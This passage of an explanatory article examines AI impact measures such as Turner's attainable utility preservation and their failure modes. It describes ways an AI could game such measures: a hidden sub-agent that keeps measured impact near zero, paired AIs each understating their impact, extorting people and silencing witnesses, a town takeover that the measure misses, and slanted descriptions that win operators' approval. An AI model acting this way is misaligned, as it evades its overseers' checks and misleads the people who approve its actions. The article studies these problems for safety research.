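Wei Dai, another participant in the 2018 discussion, disputed the claim that humans have no goals like the one about Go. He gave the counterexample "never cause an instance of extreme suffering, including in computer simulations". An advanced AI might model a person in such detail that the simulated person suffers, which alignment researchers call *mindcrime*. Turner agreed that this would be very bad and that impact measures do nothing to prevent it, but he regarded it as a separate problem that his claim was not meant to cover.

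Dai then asked about an AI that tortures people to extort others. Turner gave two reasons to expect his own measure, attainable utility preservation, to prevent this. Successful extortion would increase the AI's power, and the measure penalises gains in power. It also penalises actions that change how likely people are to leave the AI running, and people who discovered the torture would surely switch it off.

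That second reason brings in human values indirectly. Turner said elsewhere that although his measure is value-agnostic by design, it has "moderate value awareness" because the agent takes account of people's approval. XYZ could use the same measure on its own robot, which would then avoid whatever made Pebblehoarders likely to turn it off. But if approval carries a lot of weight, the measure may block too many actions. A critic objected that nearly any action makes people slightly more likely to turn an agent off, and Turner thought this might be true.

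Dai answered that an AI could extort a different group of people and force them to keep quiet. He added that causing extreme suffering might take very little physical effort, and could even be the lowest-impact way to reach some goals. Turner doubted that an agent penalised for gaining power would choose such a plan. He also wasn't sure whether a requirement about this belonged on his list, because the harms were temporary. In his view, an impact measure succeeds if people can recover from whatever the AI does. Dai found this odd, since most people think impact measures are meant to prevent bad side effects, temporary or not.

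They disagreed more about the purpose of the measure than about any prediction. "Everything it does can be put right" would greatly reassure someone who fears that AI will end human civilisation, but it offers no reassurance to the woman who loses an hour to agony. Her disapproval is the only thing that could register with the AI, and wiping her memory removes it.

### Losing control a little at a time

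The most serious reply to Turner's request for a scenario came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He pointed out that people want AI systems to do important things, such as negotiating agreements, predicting and managing the effects of new technology, and improving institutions. In the failure he considers the default, AI makes the world change faster and faster until people no longer understand what is happening. They have to rely on AI to achieve anything, and in doing so give up the ability to choose their own direction. He thought this could end in a sudden disaster, but that the world would more likely "just drift off the rails" over months or years.

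Christiano asked in what sense this would have a higher objective impact than the work people wanted the AI to do. An AI that successfully reorganises a country's institutions changes almost everyone's prospects, and so does one that slowly makes the country's citizens unable to govern themselves. A penalty strict enough to prevent the loss of self-government would also prevent the reorganisation. He accepted that low impact would be just what people needed if they had all agreed not to transform the world and were worried only about doing so by accident, but he thought that situation unlikely.

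Christiano's scenario is a catastrophe by Turner's definition, and probably an objective one. People in it have lost the ability to get what they want, and any agent in their place would have lost it too. But a penalty on each action or each AI could fail to prevent it, because no single step need be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people lose 0.1% of their remaining control every time they hand a decision to an AI. No designer would notice a loss of that size. After 1,000 such decisions they have about 37% of their control, and after 3,000 about 5%.

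Turner answered that a limit on each AI would still slow things down and would help ensure that no single system surprised everyone with a jump in its abilities. He wanted a measure under which the combined impact of many low-impact agents never exceeds the sum of their individual limits. He also hoped that such agents could answer technical questions and so help researchers solve the rest of the alignment problem. These are real benefits, but with enough agents, even small limits can add up to any total. When Turner wrote up his conjecture two years later, he set aside risks from many people deploying similar systems.

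### A helper that leaves no trace

Another reader under the 2018 list answered Turner's request with a stranger scenario. An AI finds that it can easily put a copy of itself, or some new program, on the internet without affecting its own task. This *sub-agent* has one job, which is to keep the AI's measured impact low. It spreads through the universe, taking only resources that would otherwise go to waste, such as the output of stars that nobody else has reached, and it repairs any difference that the measure would register. The designers see a score near zero, while a very powerful machine can do as it likes with everything their measure leaves out.

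Turner and the reader then argued through several moves:

- Turner said that his measure would catch the plan, because releasing such a machine changes how much an agent with an arbitrary goal could achieve.
- The reader replied that the sub-agent would replace what it took, and give other agents exactly as much help as hindrance. It would surrender its resources, or destroy them, if anyone else could gain by capturing it.
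- Turner appealed to a rule he called intent verification, which penalises steps that an agent pursuing the task alone would have no reason to take. A sub-agent whose only use is to fool the measure would break the rule.
- The reader suggested that the sub-agent could also help with the task a tiny bit, so that creating it was slightly better than doing nothing.

Turner thought some version of his rule would overcome this problem, but said it was an open question how finely the rule would have to divide up the AI's actions.

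The scenario is fanciful, and a perfect measure of everyone's abilities would rule it out, since a sub-agent that left all abilities unchanged would have done no harm of that kind. But no measure will be perfect, and the AI has a reason to look for errors in it. Arbital describes a general form of the problem. When designers penalise an AI's favourite plan, its new favourite may be a very similar plan that the penalty misses.

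Armstrong noticed a simpler case that needs no magic. Two AI systems have the same task, and each will do all of it if the other stops. Each compares the world where it acts with the world where it does nothing, and calculates that it has almost no impact because the other system would have finished the job. Yet together they may have transformed the planet. An AI could even create this situation by building its own backup.

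### Whose ability counts?

An AI could take power from humans without causing an objective catastrophe. A reader of *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* argued that a powerful agent that pursues a goal while avoiding objective catastrophes still has an incentive to remove humans from power, and would end up doing roughly the worst thing to them that leaves enough other agents unharmed. Turner replied that objective catastrophe was only a useful concept, and that he was not proposing to make AI systems avoid such catastrophes directly.

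One of his own cartoons shows why the objection is sound. You build a settlement with a farm and a source of gems. A newcomer takes it over, fortifies it and hires thugs to keep you out. You can no longer farm or trade, though the newcomer can. The newcomer could provide whatever you wanted, but might not. The total ability to grow food on that land is unchanged, but it has moved from one agent to another.

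Turner wrote in *Deducing Impact* that impact is in the eye of the beholder, so a designer who wants to measure it has to choose whose perspective to use. The choice makes a great difference. In a hypothetical town, an AI, the townspeople and a visitor, XYZ, are each scored from 0 to 100 on how well they could pursue a wide range of goals. At the start, the AI scores 20, the townspeople 70 and XYZ 40. If the AI seizes the water supply, the power station and the police, the scores become 90, 10 and 30. If it instead only locks the hospital and keeps the key, they become 20, 50 and 40. The table gives the impact of each event under four measures.

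| What the measure counts | AI takes over the town | AI locks the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses in the AI's own ability | 70 | 0 |
| Losses in the AI's own ability | 0 | 0 |
| Average change over all three, with gains cancelling losses | 0 | 7 |
| Losses in the townspeople's ability | 60 | 20 |

The measure that treats all agents alike gives the takeover a score of zero, because the AI gains what the townspeople and XYZ lose. It is the fairest of the four measures from an alien's point of view, but it fails to detect the event the designers fear most. If the designers stopped gains from cancelling losses, the average change would be 47. But if the town also contained a thousand robots that the takeover didn't affect, the average would fall to less than 1.

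Turner's own measure, in the top row, limits the AI's gains in power. He argues that this protects people indirectly, because an AI will usually need to gain power before it can do them catastrophic harm. He doesn't claim that people's abilities rise and fall with the AI's. The same reasoning is behind the conjecture, which says that goals unlike ours tend to make catastrophic plans optimal *because* those plans bring power. He makes exceptions for an "evil" AI that wants to hurt people for its own sake, and for accidents such as an AI mismanaging a power grid and setting off a nuclear war.

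One reader noticed that the conjecture is easy to misread. People teleported to the Moon tend to die because there is no oxygen, but it doesn't follow that they would live if they had some. Likewise, removing an AI's reasons to seek power might not make it safe, since something else could go wrong. The locked hospital is a small example, because people may die even though the AI gains nothing.

Measuring the townspeople's ability catches both events, but it is harder. The AI has to identify people in its model of the world, which Turner wanted to avoid, whereas it can estimate its own ability to achieve a goal without knowing what a human is. The AI also has to judge what people would really do. The townspeople might in principle regain control by typing a 40-digit code, but that doesn't help them if nobody knows the code. To exclude such possibilities, the AI has to understand human knowledge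 and habits.

A measure of people's options also needs to compare the AI's actions with doing nothing, as the gridworld agents did. Krakovna points out that without this comparison, an AI rewarded for keeping options open has a reason to take away a sandwich that somebody is about to eat.

A measure like this is still neutral about what people want. It would protect a hermit, a socialist and Rawls's man who counts blades of grass without needing a list of their goals. It isn't neutral about *whose* wants count, and XYZ would have no reason to accept it unless the designers added Pebblehoarders. Recent work has also given up other parts of neutrality. Overman and Bayati (2026) replace Turner's random goals with evaluators that can include whatever their designers care about, so they could in principle register the woman's hour of agony. But a harm that no evaluator covers would go unpenalised,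 as with any list. Random goals don't require anyone to think of a harm in advance, but they miss any harm that leaves abilities unchanged.

### Sorting good consequences from bad ones

A measure also has to let the AI do good, and good deeds can have large effects. Daniel Filan asked Krakovna on AXRP about two ways of changing the weather. In one, a butterfly flaps its wings and a year later the weather all over the Earth is different. In the other, an AI steers a hurricane into an important city. Only the second should count as a side effect, and Filan wondered what distinguishes the two, other than that people care only about the hurricane.

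A measure based on abilities handles this case well. The butterfly makes hurricanes more likely in some places and less likely in others, but nobody can tell which, so no one's expected prospects change. The steered hurricane lowers the expected prospects of everyone in the city, including any Pebblehoarders there. A measure based on physical change would treat the two alike, and Arbital warns that an AI using such a measure might reason that, since it is bound to disturb all the air anyway, it may as well send the air where it likes.

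One suggested repair is to count only the effects that the AI can foresee. Arbital's counterexample is an AI that releases a poison without knowing whom it will hurt. A measure based on people's expected abilities can handle this case sensibly. If a poison will kill one resident in a thousand in a city of a million, each resident's prospects fall by only 0.1%, but the total loss is a thousand lives, so the designer must add up the losses rather than check them one person at a time.

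The article gives five consequences that would be hard to sort correctly with a generic measure without further value judgements. The table scores them on a measure that adds up how much people's abilities change in either direction. The scores are estimates, since nobody has run such a measure on these cases.

| Consequence | Score it should get | Change in people's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for cancer leads people to notice they are well, hospitals to earn less and the population to rise | Low | High, because patients gain years of life |
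| Shutting down a nuclear power plant releases radioactivity | High | High |
| Pink nanomachines go on copying themselves and eat bystanders | High | High |
| Ordinary pink paint makes car owners gasp | Low | Low |
| A well-chosen task makes it less likely that a hostile AI will consume the galaxies | Low | Extremely high, because it may save everyone |

The measure gives the right answer in three of the five cases and fails in the two that are very good for people. Counting only losses to people would give the right answer in all five, apart from some hospitals' lost income. This favours measuring human abilities and ignoring gains. When the earlier gridworld agents counted only losses, they failed to accept shutdown, but they were measuring their own abilities. A measure of people's losses would include losing the ability to switch off an AI.

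The measure's success depends on first specifying whose losses matter. A cure for cancer is very bad for cancer cells, and a human who survives because of it may compete with XYZ for pebbles. The five verdicts that Yudkowsky wanted are human judgments, and an alien might reach different ones.

Yudkowsky considered sorting the cases without reference to losses: the AI could treat only *unusual* consequences of finishing its task as impact. Most ways of painting cars pink will lead people to notice, and few will lead to bystanders being eaten, so only the second would count. But if the AI shuts down a nuclear plant, people want it to be especially careful to prevent a leak, not to aim for a typical amount of leakage.

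He also warned that an AI might undo the good it does, as the gridworld agents did when they put the rescued vase back on the belt. After curing cancer, it might kill enough people to keep the annual number of deaths the same. Adding up each person's losses separately removes this incentive, because every death then adds to the penalty.

### Asking the operators

Yudkowsky thought that a generic measure might still be useful even if none can separate welcome effects from unwelcome ones. Operators could approve a few expected consequences by hand, such as people noticing that they feel healthier and more people being alive to use resources, and the AI would minimise all other effects. Alternatively, the AI could list its plan's large effects in order of size for the operators, who would decide which to accept.

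This means a measure no longer needs to recognise that a cure for cancer is good and a radiation leak is bad, since it can put both at the top of the list and let a person cross one of them off. Missing an effect can be catastrophic, while a false alarm only wastes the operators' time. Yudkowsky therefore sets the standard that the operators should know about every effect people would intuitively call large.

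Asteroid strikes, radiation leaks and takeovers would meet this standard if the measure looked at people's abilities. Agents with different goals who live as humans do would largely agree on these events. The operators supply the values for a short list of specific effects, which is much easier than writing down everything they care about in advance. A slow loss of control would be harder to catch, though the list could include the total effect of the last 3,000 decisions as well as the effect of the next one.

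The hour of agony would rank far down the list, next to an hour of sleep. To rank it higher, someone would have to tell the AI that suffering matters in itself, which is a human value that XYZ doesn't share. Adding a few such items would take far less work than describing all of human morality, but the designers would fail to think of some.

Asking people also gives the AI a reason to influence their answers. Arbital notes that designers would have to prevent an AI from preferring that its programmers approve more effects, or from seeking out effects they are likely to approve by mistake. An operator who sees "hospital incomes will fall" may approve the effect without wondering how they will fall. The AI's description of an effect therefore matters as much as the effect's size, and a measure of size doesn't help operators judge whether the description is honest.
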